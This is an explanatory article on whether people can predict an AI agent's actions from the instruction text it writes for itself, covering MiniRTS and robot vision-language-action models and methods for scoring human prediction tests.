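# Whether people can predict an agent's actions from the text it acts through

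## Agents that act through text they write for themselves

Some artificial agents write a short piece of ordinary language and then act on it. For example, a household robot writes "pick up the plate" and moves its arm towards the plate, or a game-playing program writes "attack peasants" and sends out its soldiers. An *agent* here is any system that takes in observations of its surroundings and outputs *actions*, the smallest moves it can make, such as a motor command or an order to a single game piece. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its actions from its observations, and is now usually a trained neural network.

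Engineers build agents this way partly because it improves performance and partly because people can read the text. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) write in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* that such designs promise an "effective and interpretable interface between planning and control". On one fairly demanding reading, "interpretable" could mean that someone who reads the text can predict what the agent will do next. Few studies have asked people to make that prediction, so much of the evidence is indirect. Either language models make the prediction in place of people, or researchers check whether the text and the action agree without involving a reader.

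### An instructor and an executor in a strategy game

The running example is MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Each player starts with a town hall and a few peasants. Peasants mine resources and construct buildings, the buildings produce soldiers, and the soldiers try to destroy the other side's base. Spearmen are strong against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen, as in rock-paper-scissors. The map is a 32-by-32 grid, newly generated for each game, and players see only the parts near their own units.

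In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) first had pairs of people play one side of the game together. One person typed instructions in free English but could not control the units. The other controlled the units and was told to follow the instructions without worrying about winning. Both had the same partial view of the map. The instructor could issue a warning when the partner strayed from an instruction, and scripts checked whether newcomers did as instructed, such as whether a barrack was built after "build a barrack". The pairs played 5,392 games against scripted opponents and produced 76,045 instructions, each recorded with the actions that followed it. An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, or about one every 70 seconds, and each instruction covered roughly seven low-level actions.

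Hu and colleagues trained two networks on these records to imitate the two human roles. The *instructor* produces a message based on the situation, and the *executor* turns the message into moves. Jacob and colleagues write the instructor as I(m | o), the probability of message m given observation o, and the executor as E(a | m, o), the probability of action a given m and o.

The instructor that played best scores the 500 most common human instructions against the current state of the game and selects one, instead of writing its own. A separate yes-or-no output determines whether to issue a new instruction or keep the previous one. The executor then takes each unit in turn and selects one of seven action types (idle, continue, gather, attack, train a unit, build a building, move), followed by a target, which might be an enemy, a map cell or a type of soldier. Its inputs include the map, the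 units' health, the available money and the last five instructions, with each instruction weighted by how relevant it seems to the unit.

Suppose enemy cavalry comes into view and the instructor issues the instruction "build spearman". This is a *subgoal*, an aim larger than one action and smaller than winning. If a barrack is already standing, the executor can order it to train a spearman. On the same turn, the executor also has to choose an action for every peasant, archer and catapult on its side, and the instruction has no bearing on those choices.

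Against a network that copied the same people's moves without language, the pair won 57.9 per cent of games, lost 30.5 per cent and drew the rest. The experiments also give a rough measure of how much the instructions help a network predict what the human executors do. Hu and colleagues scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the network gives a lower probability to what the person did. The penalty was 3.15 without instructions and 2.88 with them, a drop of less than a tenth. This average probably understates how much an instruction helps at the moment it arrives, because it includes many moments when players simply carried on with what they were doing. The network also received each unit's previous action as input, which already reflects much of the effect of earlier instructions.

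Hu and colleagues report two faults that matter for predicting the agent's actions from its instructions. The instructor sometimes gave impossible orders, such as attacking with a unit it did not own. The executor sometimes acted without any instruction, partly because the human players had done so and partly, they write, because it had failed to learn how actions depend on instructions.

### Why the text alone cannot fix the moves

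On turns with the most possible actions, the instruction carries too little information to identify exactly what the agent will do. A choice among 500 messages carries at most log₂ 500 bits, or just under 9. Jacob and colleagues put the number of distinct joint actions (one action for every unit at once) at up to 10²⁴ on a single turn, and identifying one of those takes log₂ 10²⁴ bits, or about 80. If the 500 instructions divided the joint actions evenly, each would cover 2 × 10²¹ of them. All five recent instructions together carry at most about 45 bits, well short of 80.

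Both figures are upper bounds, not measured entropies. Nine bits would require the instructor to use all 500 messages equally often, but people used them very unevenly. "Attack." occurs 527 times in the data, while the hundredth most common instruction occurs about 40 times. The 80-bit bound is even looser because nearly all of the 10²⁴ combinations are absurd, such as sending every peasant to a different corner of the map, and a competent executor gives them almost no probability.

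The limit on how much information the text can carry also comes from the menu of 500 instructions, not from English. Human instructions averaged 9.5 words from a vocabulary of 5,007. At up to 12.3 bits per word, freely chosen words could carry about 117 bits per instruction. Real sentences carry far less because grammar and sense rule out most strings of words, and an instruction that spelled out every unit's move would defeat the purpose of giving instructions.

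The situation determines much of what the text leaves open. If there is one idle peasant and one mine nearby, "Send idle peasant to mine" almost completely describes the next move, and a person watching the screen can work out the rest as well as the executor can. Other influences are harder for a reader to identify. These are habits the executor picked up in training, numerical states inside the network, and chance, since the policy outputs probabilities and the program draws an action from them. A *hidden determinant* is anything that affects the action and that a reader cannot recover from the text and the visible situation. The arithmetic shows that a forecast made from the text alone has to leave most of the turn open, but it doesn't show how much of that is due to hidden determinants.

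### Strict and leaky bottlenecks

*Bottleneck text* is text that an agent produces before acting and that its action-choosing part takes as input. Despite the name, in most designs the agent's actions don't depend on this text alone.

In a *strict bottleneck* the executor receives only the text. Jacob and colleagues analyse a toy signalling game in which the instructor receives a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". The executor pushes a button after seeing only the message, so its formula is E(a | m), without o. The message and the action are one bit each, so there is no gap of the kind that MiniRTS has. Someone who reads "push red" can forecast the button, provided that the executor still uses the words in their ordinary sense. Training can change how the executor uses them, a failure that researchers call semantic drift.

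In a *leaky bottleneck*, the executor also receives the situation or other internal signals. MiniRTS and all the robots described below are leaky. Engineers have a good reason to allow this, since a robot arm must see a plate to pick it up. But the executor may come to rely on the other inputs and use the text only as a hint, or ignore it.

A *post-hoc explanation* is text about an action, written by a process that did not produce the action. If a language model watched a replay of a MiniRTS game and wrote "it trained spearmen to stop the cavalry", the sentence might be right, but deleting it would not change the game. Deleting bottleneck text can change the action, though researchers have to determine by experiment whether it does in a given leaky design.

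### From latent language to robots

The idea of routing decisions through sentences that the system supplies for itself is the subject of Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*. ("Latent" means that the text is an intermediate quantity inside the system, which nobody provides at test time.) One of their tasks is a treasure hunt. An agent walks about a small map, avoids water and digs once. The treasure always lies at a fixed offset from some landmark, and the agent starts out without knowing which landmark or which offset. Training proceeds in steps:

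1. On 250 practice tasks, a network learns to act on human-written descriptions of where the treasure lies.
2. On a new task, a second network proposes 100 descriptions.
3. The agent tries the descriptions out, over 1,000 episodes in all, and keeps the one that earned the most reward.
4. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network towards whatever earns reward, then improves the policy further.

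Andreas and colleagues describe forcing decisions through a "linguistic bottleneck", but in the treasure hunt the policy takes in the map as well as the description, so the bottleneck leaks by the definition above. The fourth step further weakens the connection between the description and the policy's actions because it changes the network but not the description. By the end, the description may no longer match the policy.

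Robot builders adopted the two-level version. Their executors are mostly *vision-language-action models*, networks that are first trained on images and text and then learn to output movements from recorded demonstrations. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), a high-level policy uses camera images to select an instruction, and a low-level policy moves the arms, guided by that instruction. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, the high-level model takes open-ended requests ("can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?") and outputs short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". It produces a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. The low-level model receives the command along with the camera images and joint positions.

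In *Hi Robot*, the high-level model can add a remark for the user, such as a confirmation, to its command for the low-level model. A speech program reads the remark aloud, and the system removes it before passing the command on. A bystander therefore hears the remark but not the command that directs the arm.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, merged the two levels into one network that runs twice. Write g for the overall request, o for the observation, s for the subtask in words and a for the movements. The design is then

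π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, g).

The second factor is the instructor, which takes the overall request g ("clean the bedroom") and the camera images and produces a subtask such as "pick up pillow". The first factor is the executor, which does not take g as an input. On paper, the request can therefore affect the robot's movements only through the subtask, though the scene can also affect them directly. The subtask leaves at least as much about the movements unspecified as the instructions in MiniRTS do, since it is only a few words long and the robot needs 18 or 19 numbers fifty times a second.

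Black and colleagues also tested a variant that learned from subtask labels in training but wrote no subtasks at run time. It came second among everything they tried, behind the full system and ahead of a version in which a human expert supplied the subtasks. They conclude that much of the benefit of subtask language comes from training on it. This is a problem for anyone trying to predict a robot's actions from its text, because the robot can do a good share of what the subtasks taught it without writing any.

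Later systems mostly give the executor more inputs. In *π*0.6* (2025), the part that generates movements runs after the subtask text is written, but it can also use activations from the rest of the model, which are numerical states that never become words. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) passes down the original request along with the generated instruction, which removes the one strict feature of π0.5. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) add the overall task, a history of camera frames, settings for speed and quality, and generated pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds ahead. They add the pictures because of the bit-count problem, since "open the fridge door" leaves out how the arm should grasp the handle. *τ0-VLA* (2026) explicitly uses one policy to choose the subtask and another to decide how to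 execute it. *PDRVLA* (2026) makes the text optional, so the same robot can write a subtask first or move without one.

Ai and colleagues also write that when training recordings always show a robot doing the same thing in a given scene, an executor trained on them will often ignore its text there and repeat the habit. They tested for this by asking for the reverse of a familiar job, with the trash to go in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash, and report that π0.7 follows such requests much better than its predecessors did.

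MiniRTS also differs from most of these robots in where its training text came from. In MiniRTS, the instructions came first, and a person then acted on them. For π0.5, annotators labelled the subtasks in recorded robot data, and the model learned to produce such labels before moving. The labels therefore described finished behaviour in training and became bottleneck text only at run time. In a smaller part of the π0.5 data, the instructions came first, as in MiniRTS, because expert users commanded a working robot step by step in words.

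### How much each kind of text is meant to settle

"Build spearman" and "the treasure is left of the heart" are both bottleneck text, but they commit the agent to very different amounts of behaviour. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), the upper level can hand down "an appropriate intermediate subtask, plan, or goal", and people who study or supervise agents may come across other kinds of text. The table orders these kinds roughly by how much behaviour they commit the agent to, from least to most.

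| Kind of text | Example | What it is meant to settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | "Quality: 5" | The manner of a whole run | Which act comes next |
| Subgoal | "Build spearman" | One outcome in the near future | The moves that lead to it, and everything the other units do |
| Plan | "Attack archers, then peasants" | Several outcomes and their order | The moves, the timing, and what happens if a step fails |
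| Running thoughts | "Cavalry is close, so this peasant should run" | Each action in turn, with new text at every step | Steps for which the agent has not yet written anything |
| General rule | "If attacked retreat south" | The response in every situation that fits the condition | Situations outside the condition, and the exact moves |

Engineers fix the descriptor in advance, as a setting in π0.7's prompt. The subgoal and the running thought are made up for illustration. The plan and the rule are human instructions from the MiniRTS data. Thought Cloning, a method in which the agent writes thoughts as it acts, belongs in the fourth row. The treasure descriptions of Andreas and colleagues belong in the last row, along with the rules in a later method, Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck.

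How well a person can predict an agent's actions depends on whether the kind of text they read suits the question. Someone who reads "build spearman" has a fair basis for predicting which soldier the agent will build next, but almost none for predicting what it would do on a different map. A general rule is relevant to maps that have not come up yet, but it may be of little use for predicting the next two seconds.

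### Readable, faithful and predictive

Text is *readable* if people find it clear and sensible, whether or not it is accurate. It is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the action. It is *predictive* if people who read it forecast the action better than people who know only the situation. Good text would have all three properties, but each can occur without the others.

Suppose a MiniRTS executor trains spearmen whenever enemy cavalry is in view, regardless of its instructions. Its instructor learned from the same human games, so it outputs "build spearman" on exactly those occasions. A newcomer who does not know the rules of the game can use the instruction to predict the spearman correctly every time. The text is readable and, for this reader, predictive. It is not faithful, because the cavalry determined the action and any other instruction would have had the same result. The text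 does not help an expert who already knows to train spearmen against cavalry, so whether it is predictive depends on the reader.

The second executor does depend on its instructions, but training has swapped the meanings of two words, so "create spearman" now produces a swordman. Jacob and colleagues give this mismatch as their example of drift. The newcomer predicts a spearman and is wrong every time, while someone who has watched a few rounds and worked out the swap is right every time. The text is faithful as a string of letters, because it controls which soldier appears, but unfaithful in its ordinary English meaning. The ordinary meaning is what matters to a reader who has only that to go on.

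Published results show milder versions of the same separation. In another task of Andreas and colleagues, a network looks at four pictures that share a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to judge whether a fifth picture belongs. It was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although its descriptions rarely matched the true feature. In some cases only a fragment of the description mattered, such as the mention of a circle. A person who relied on the whole description would presumably misjudge some pictures that the network got right. In a string-editing task, the network was correct 80 per cent of the time with descriptions it had inferred itself and 75 per cent with descriptions written by people. The difference is partly due to careless annotators, who sometimes wrote that they had no idea what the rule was, but the wording that works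 best for an executor may still differ from the wording a person would choose.

Evaluations of robots tend to measure whether a command makes sense. In *Hi Robot*, human evaluators judged whether each command was consistent with the user's request and with the scene, and separately recorded how many objects ended up in the right place. Neither score tested whether a person could predict what the arm would do next from the command alone.

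## How a prediction test is run and scored

A prediction test asks people what an agent will do before they see it act. In MiniRTS, the experimenter could pause a recorded game just before the agent acts and show a person the part of the map that the agent can see. The person answers a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which soldier the barrack will train next. The experimenter then reveals the agent's current instruction, such as "build spearman", and asks again, or shows the instruction to a different person and asks them the same question. An answer is correct if it matches what the agent did next, even if the agent played badly.

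*Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs from the information given about the system. Most methods for measuring it come from work on classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories, and need some adapting for agents.

### Forward and counterfactual prediction

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two prediction tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and says what must change to get a different output that the experimenter chose.

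Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second task. The experimenters edit the input, and the person reads an explanation of the original output, then predicts the output for the edited input. This is easier to run on a large scale than asking people to invent edits. Both versions are still in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the task as Hase and Bansal do, while participants in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) had to change an attribute so that the prediction changed. The results of the two versions aren't interchangeable, because someone who knows one edit that changes the output may still be unable to predict the effect of an edit that somebody else picked.

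For an agent, *forward prediction* means forecasting what it will do in the situation shown. *Counterfactual prediction* means forecasting what it would do in a changed situation, after reading its text for the original one. With bottleneck text, the second task is ambiguous because the experimenter can either rerun the whole agent or keep the old instruction. Suppose a person reads "build spearman" with enemy cavalry in view, and the experimenter then replaces the cavalry with swordmen. If the whole agent runs again, the instructor may now write "build cavalry", so the person has to forecast both the new instruction and the executor's response to it. If the old instruction stays in place, the person only has to forecast what the executor does with an instruction that no longer suits the map. The second version would expose an executor that responds only to the cavalry, because it would stop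 building spearmen when the cavalry disappeared.

The choice of changed situations also affects the score. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict a language model's answers to altered questions. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 points, depending on how the researchers had altered the questions, though with 100 questions of each kind, much of that spread could be due to chance. When the new question nearly paraphrased the old one, many people predicted correctly without an explanation by assuming the answer would stay the same. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing edits so that the model's output changed half the time.

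### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used one model that classified excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another that classified people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. The students received one of five kinds of explanation, few of which resembled an agent's instructions. For example, LIME lists a few words or attributes with a weight for each, Prototype shows the most similar case from a stored set, and Composite combines several kinds of explanation.

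The forward test had four steps:

1. The students studied 16 examples, with the true answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

The explanations came with the study examples, not the test items, so they could not simply give away the answers. In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, its true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and later with one.

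Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong on half the forward test items, because otherwise a student could do well by solving each item and assuming the model would get it right too. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, likewise recommend over-sampling a model's errors. A game has no answer key, but experimenters can similarly include many moments when the agent departs from what a good player would do.

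The students had to answer every item, which prevents an explanation that covers only a few cases from looking better than it is. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) instead scores only the changed questions that readers think the explanation settles. With a rule such as "If attacked retreat south", forced answers measure how much the rule helps over a whole game, and the selective score measures how reliable it is when it applies. Both measures are useful, but a rule that almost never applies can still get a high selective score.

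Before seeing the explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63 per cent of outputs on the reviews and 71 per cent on the income data. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and Prototype raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual test, each with a 95 per cent interval of about 9 points either way. None of the other estimates was clearly different from zero, and several were negative. Hase and Bansal divided the same 2,166 responses once by dataset and once by type of test, which gave 20 estimates. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Two did, so the evidence that even these two methods help is fairly weak.

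The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for how well they showed why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal compared these ratings with whether the student then predicted correctly. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On the income data, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that a modest relationship is possible, but they found no evidence of one. The Composite explanations had some of the highest ratings and did not clearly improve accuracy, so asking people whether an explanation helped is not a reliable replacement for testing their predictions.

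### Why the order of the guesses matters

Having the same person guess without the text and then with it keeps differences in skill between people from affecting the comparison. Hase and Bansal write that, by design, any improvement in the second round comes only from the explanations. This is probably too strong, because by the second round the students had already seen every test item, and in the forward test they had also studied the examples twice. None of the ten groups went through both rounds without explanations, so an improvement could be partly due to practice or be hidden by tiredness. People may also stick to their first answer, or change it because they think the experimenter expects the new text to make a difference.

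Scores can also rise between rounds by luck, because people who do unusually badly in the first round tend to do better in the second even without help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups whose first-round scores were above average or just below it.

Reversing the order for half the participants, the usual remedy for order effects, doesn't work here because a person who has read "build spearman" can't forget it. Experimenters can instead use different people for the two conditions, which requires more participants, or use the same people with different items. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested themselves on 600 items. They randomly assigned whether a reader saw the input, the explanation or both, and nobody saw the same item in two ways. A third option is to keep the two rounds but add a group that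 guesses twice without any text, then subtract that group's improvement from the improvement of those who received the text.

### Prediction gain

*Prediction gain* is the accuracy of readers who have the text minus the accuracy of readers who have only the situation. The normalised version divides this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with text − accuracy without) / (ceiling − accuracy without)

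The ceiling is the accuracy of the best possible forecaster, which is below 100 per cent if the agent acts partly at random.

Suppose an agent has four possible actions. Readers predict the right one 55 per cent of the time from the situation alone and 70 per cent of the time with the text, so the prediction gain is 15 points. Measuring from the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing would give a gain of 45 points, but 30 of those come from the situation. If the agent's randomness limits accuracy to 90 per cent, the text could have added at most 35 points, so it provided 43 per cent (15/35) of the possible gain.

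*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but fixes the ceiling at 100 per cent, which would give 15/45, or 33 per cent, in this example. For two of the language models studied, the paper also estimates the highest possible score given the models' randomness. Rescaling by those limits raises the two models' scores from 36 and 35 per cent to about 46 and 38 per cent, so they no longer appear almost equally well explained.

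A gain of 15 points is hard to measure precisely. With 100 independent answers in each condition, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points. Narrowing that to 5 points either way would take about 700 answers per condition. Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 answers for each combination of dataset and explanation method, and their intervals extended 9 to 13 points either way.

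Normalised gain becomes unstable when readers score close to the highest attainable score without the text. If they score 88 per cent without it and the ceiling is 90, one extra point counts as half of the attainable gain.

Neither kind of gain measures how predictable the agent is. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a language model to behave in line with rules it had stated. The training made the model's behaviour more predictable in general, so accuracy without the stated rule rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent, which held down the normalised gain. Someone who only wanted to predict the model's next action would probably still prefer the retrained model. Studies should therefore report accuracy with and without the stated rule, not just the gain.

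### Controls

The situation-only condition measures how well readers predict without the text, but adding the text could improve their predictions for reasons that have little to do with what it means. A text-only condition, in which readers see "build spearman" and no map, measures how well they predict from the words alone. In a strict bottleneck, it also gives them the same input the executor gets.

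Another control pairs the current map with a fluent instruction from a different game, such as "attack peasants". If this also raises accuracy, the improvement may come from being reminded which moves exist, or from looking at the map for longer. The borrowed instruction has to be possible on the current map, since readers will disregard an order to attack with a unit that the agent doesn't own. Borrowed text can also mislead people and lower their accuracy below the situation-only level. Comparing real text with borrowed text would then exaggerate what the real text adds, so the experimenter also needs the situation-only condition.

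A more demanding control gives readers text about the same situation by a different writer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer. Their readers, also language models, kept 88 to 95 per cent of the normalised gain, so most of what helped them was not specific to the model they were predicting. In MiniRTS, a strong human player could write the substitute instructions. If readers predict the agent's actions equally well from those, they have learned from the agent's own text what a sensible player would do, but little about this particular agent.

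### Finding the ceiling

To estimate the ceiling, the experimenter restores the same moment of the game many times, lets the agent act, and counts how often it takes each action. If it trains a spearman in 90 runs out of 100, the best single forecast for that moment is right about 90 per cent of the time. Averaging this accuracy over many moments gives the ceiling. This is straightforward in a simulated game but much harder in a kitchen, where nobody can return every object to its exact position.

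Too few runs make the ceiling on forecasting accuracy look higher than it is. If an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, the more common one will make up 75 per cent of three runs on average, although no forecaster can expect to be right more than half the time. The experimenter can avoid this by finding the most common action in one set of runs and counting how often it occurs in another.

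With bottleneck text, the experimenter also has to keep the text the same across reruns. Suppose the instructor writes "build spearman" half the time and "build archer" the other half, and the executor always complies. Rerunning the whole agent would give a ceiling of 50 per cent, but a person who reads the instruction can be right every time. In the notation used earlier for MiniRTS, the ceiling for someone who reads the message is the largest value of E(a | m, o) over all actions a, averaged over the situations o and messages m in the test. This ceiling is never lower than the one for someone who sees only the situation.

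The runs should also restore the executor's internal state, such as its record of previous instructions. Then only chance keeps the ceiling below a perfect score. Any gap between the readers' score and the ceiling comes from the readers' mistakes or from factors they can't see, and the score alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

### Text that names the action

A reader who sees the instruction "build spearman" can easily predict that the agent will build a spearman. Whether that should count in the text's favour depends on where the text came from.

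Hase and colleagues call this problem *leakage* when it occurs in post-hoc explanations. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what might happen to runners who push themselves too hard. The answer is "exhaustion", and the explanation is that such runners are likely to be exhausted. An observer can predict the answer from the explanation without learning anything about how the model reached it.

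Their correction starts with the text-only condition. An item counts as leaking if the observer, in most of their experiments a language model, can predict the output from the explanation alone. They calculate the prediction gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items and take the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 90 explanations out of 100 leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 17 points, but LAS is 5 because it weights the two groups equally. This correction can completely change how a system is judged. In one test, a model judged how pairs of sentences relate, and an observer who saw its explanations predicted 93.7 per cent of its answers. LAS was still −15.8 points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended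 to mislead the observer.

Hase and colleagues correct for leakage because they want to know what else an explanation contributes, not because they regard leakage as a fault in itself. They estimate that explanations written by people leak about 85 per cent of the time on one of their two datasets and 97 per cent on the other. The correction gives non-leaking items half the total weight however few there are, so with 97 per cent leakage a handful of unusual explanations can change the score a lot.

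Bottleneck text can legitimately name the action, because a person who reads it before the agent acts has a real forecast. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) list ways to test people's understanding of agents trained by reward. They consider it a drawback of next-action tests that explanations can't include the next action, since including it can be useful or even necessary.

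When the text names the action, the test shows only whether the agent does what it wrote. The reader's accuracy will be close to the rate at which the executor complies, which a script could measure without any readers. It makes sense to keep Hase and colleagues' division between leaking items, where the text gives away the answer, and non-leaking items, but to report the gain in accuracy from the text separately for each group instead of averaging the two. Experimenters can also ask about something the instruction leaves open, such as what the archers will do while the barrack trains a spearman. If the text helps readers answer that question, they have learned more from it than the action it names.

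### How far ahead and how finely

Prediction tests also differ in how far ahead people have to look. The table applies three of Gyevnar and Towers' measures to MiniRTS.

| What people predict | Example | How to decide who was right | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | What will this peasant do now? | Compare with the agent's next action | Can be easy to guess, and explains little of a long game |
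| Next subgoal | What will the agent try to achieve in the next minute? | Researchers label the recorded behaviour by hand | No agreed definition of a subgoal |
| Goal of the whole episode | Is this agent trying to win quickly or to protect its peasants? | Train one agent on each goal and see whether people can tell which they are watching | Requires several trained agents |

With bottleneck text, using the agent's own instruction as the right answer to the subgoal question would be circular, because the same text would be both the evidence and the answer key. The experimenter can instead ask about an outcome, such as whether a new spearman will appear within 70 seconds.

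Text that is nearly perfect for predicting an agent's next action can be almost useless for predicting further ahead. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. Those who read a description of its next action were right 28.7 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. They would presumably have scored almost perfectly if asked to predict the next action instead.

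Predicting further ahead isn't always harder. Whether a spearman appears within a minute may be easy to predict, since many different sequences of moves lead to one. Predicting the exact sequence does get harder as it gets longer. Someone who predicts each move correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time.

How the experimenter divides actions into categories can change the score just as much. Suppose the agent sends a peasant to one of ten equally good map cells beside a mine, chosen at random. If people have to name the cell, they can score at most 10 per cent on average, whatever the agent wrote before the choice. If they only have to predict that the peasant will go to the mine, they can score 100 per cent. But very broad categories can make the text unnecessary. Units in MiniRTS often continue what they were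 doing, so a person who always answers "continue" may score well without reading anything.

When there are too many actions to list, Gyevnar and Towers suggest offering people a subset. The wrong options then largely determine how hard the test is. "Spearman" is easy to pick if the alternatives are soldiers that the agent doesn't have the resources to train, and the situation-only score will be high. If the alternatives are all soldiers that it could train at that moment, the instruction can help more.

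## What people predicted when given text about an agent

There appears to be no published experiment in which people read an agent's bottleneck text and then predict its actions. In the closest experiments, people predicted an agent's behaviour after reading post-hoc explanations, which the agent never used. In other work, people read the same English rules that agents had learned from, but the researchers measured how well those people did a task, not how well they predicted the agent.

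These experiments are still informative because the reader's task is much the same. Someone who reads that an engineer is heading for the rubble in room (2, 2) has to predict the next move from a stated purpose, whether the agent wrote the sentence before moving or a language model wrote it afterwards. Post-hoc text can mislead because its writer misjudged the agent, whereas the risk with bottleneck text is that the executor doesn't do what it describes.

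### A search-and-rescue experiment

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, asked 29 people, mostly university students, to predict the moves of two agents in a simulated disaster area of 20 rooms. A medic can rescue victims, and an engineer can clear rubble, which may hide victims. On each turn, an agent either moves to an adjacent room or uses its ability. The agents follow one of three strategies. Under Search, they explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone. Under Rescue, they clear rubble and rescue victims as they find them. Under Fixed, they ignore both and walk a set route. The participants did not know which strategies the agents might follow.

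The explanations came from a three-step pipeline:

1. **Copy the agent into a decision tree.** A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether room (2, 2) contains rubble, that ends in an action. The tree learns to imitate the agent's moves. Its training data include situations that the tree reaches when it acts by itself, because otherwise one early mistake could take it somewhere it had never learned to handle.
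2. **Extract the decision path.** For the current situation, a program follows the tree from the first check to the action and lists the checks along the way.
3. **Have a language model write the explanation.** The model receives a description of the game, a guide to reading the list, three worked examples by a human expert, and finally the list and the action to explain.

The list contains no goals, so the language model has to infer one from what the checks are about. Under Search, most checks concern whether rooms have been explored, while under Rescue they concern rubble. In one worked example, 29 of the 32 checks are negative (for example, the engineer is not in room (3, 2)). In the explanation, the expert singles out the rubble in room (2, 2) and suggests that the engineer may be moving east to remove it.

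Each participant watched an animation of an agent's moves and predicted the next one. The participant then read an explanation of the agent's latest move, marked any false statements in it, and predicted again. There were four kinds of explanation:

- *path text*, the output of the pipeline
- *sample text*, which a language model wrote from examples of situations and the agent's actions in them, without the tree
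- *template text*, a plain wording of the decision path
- *expert text*, by a person who knew the game well

None of this text influenced the agents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how an agent decides, but argue that they only need to be accurate enough to be useful.

### How much the explanations helped

Zhang and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. If someone is right half the time without help, an odds ratio of 4 means they are right 80 per cent of the time with help, and an odds ratio of 14 means they are right 93 per cent of the time.

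People predicted the agent's actions better with path text than with no text, sample text or template text. The odds ratios were about 4, 14 and 18, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on which ratio belongs to which comparison.

| Path text compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Sample text | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template text | 18.1 | 4.0 |

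The two labellings give different answers to whether a poor explanation is worse than none. Dividing one ratio by another gives a rough comparison between the weaker texts and no text. For a person who is right 50 per cent of the time without an explanation, the main text's labelling implies that sample text would reduce this to about 22 per cent and template text to about 18 per cent, so both would be badly misleading. The appendix's labelling implies about 44 per cent with sample text and about 78 per cent with template text.

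The appendix is probably right. Participants guessed without text before every explanation, so there are about four times as many answers without text as with any one kind of text. The comparison with no text should therefore usually be the most precise of the three. The ratio of 14.2 has the smallest standard error (0.44 on the log scale, against 0.51 and 0.62), and only the appendix reports it for that comparison. This isn't conclusive, because the regressions also include control variables that could affect the standard errors.

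Path text helped under either labelling, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The ratio against no text is 4.0 under one labelling, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 11, and 14.2 under the other, with an interval of about 6 to 33.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between path text and expert text, and concluded that the two are on a par. That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 16 matched pairs of answers had one right prediction and one wrong one, and the reported p-value of 0.455 implies that these split 10 to 6. Significance would have required a split of at least 13 to 3, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

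### What the second guess measured

The wording of the instructions is one of several features of the experiment that make it hard to apply the result to bottleneck text. The introductory slides told participants to decide "What's the agent's next move according to the explanation", so someone who doubted an explanation could reasonably have followed it anyway. This would make their guesses more accurate when the text was right, and less accurate when it was wrong, than if they had been free to ignore it. The second guess therefore partly measures whether the text was accurate and whether people understood it.

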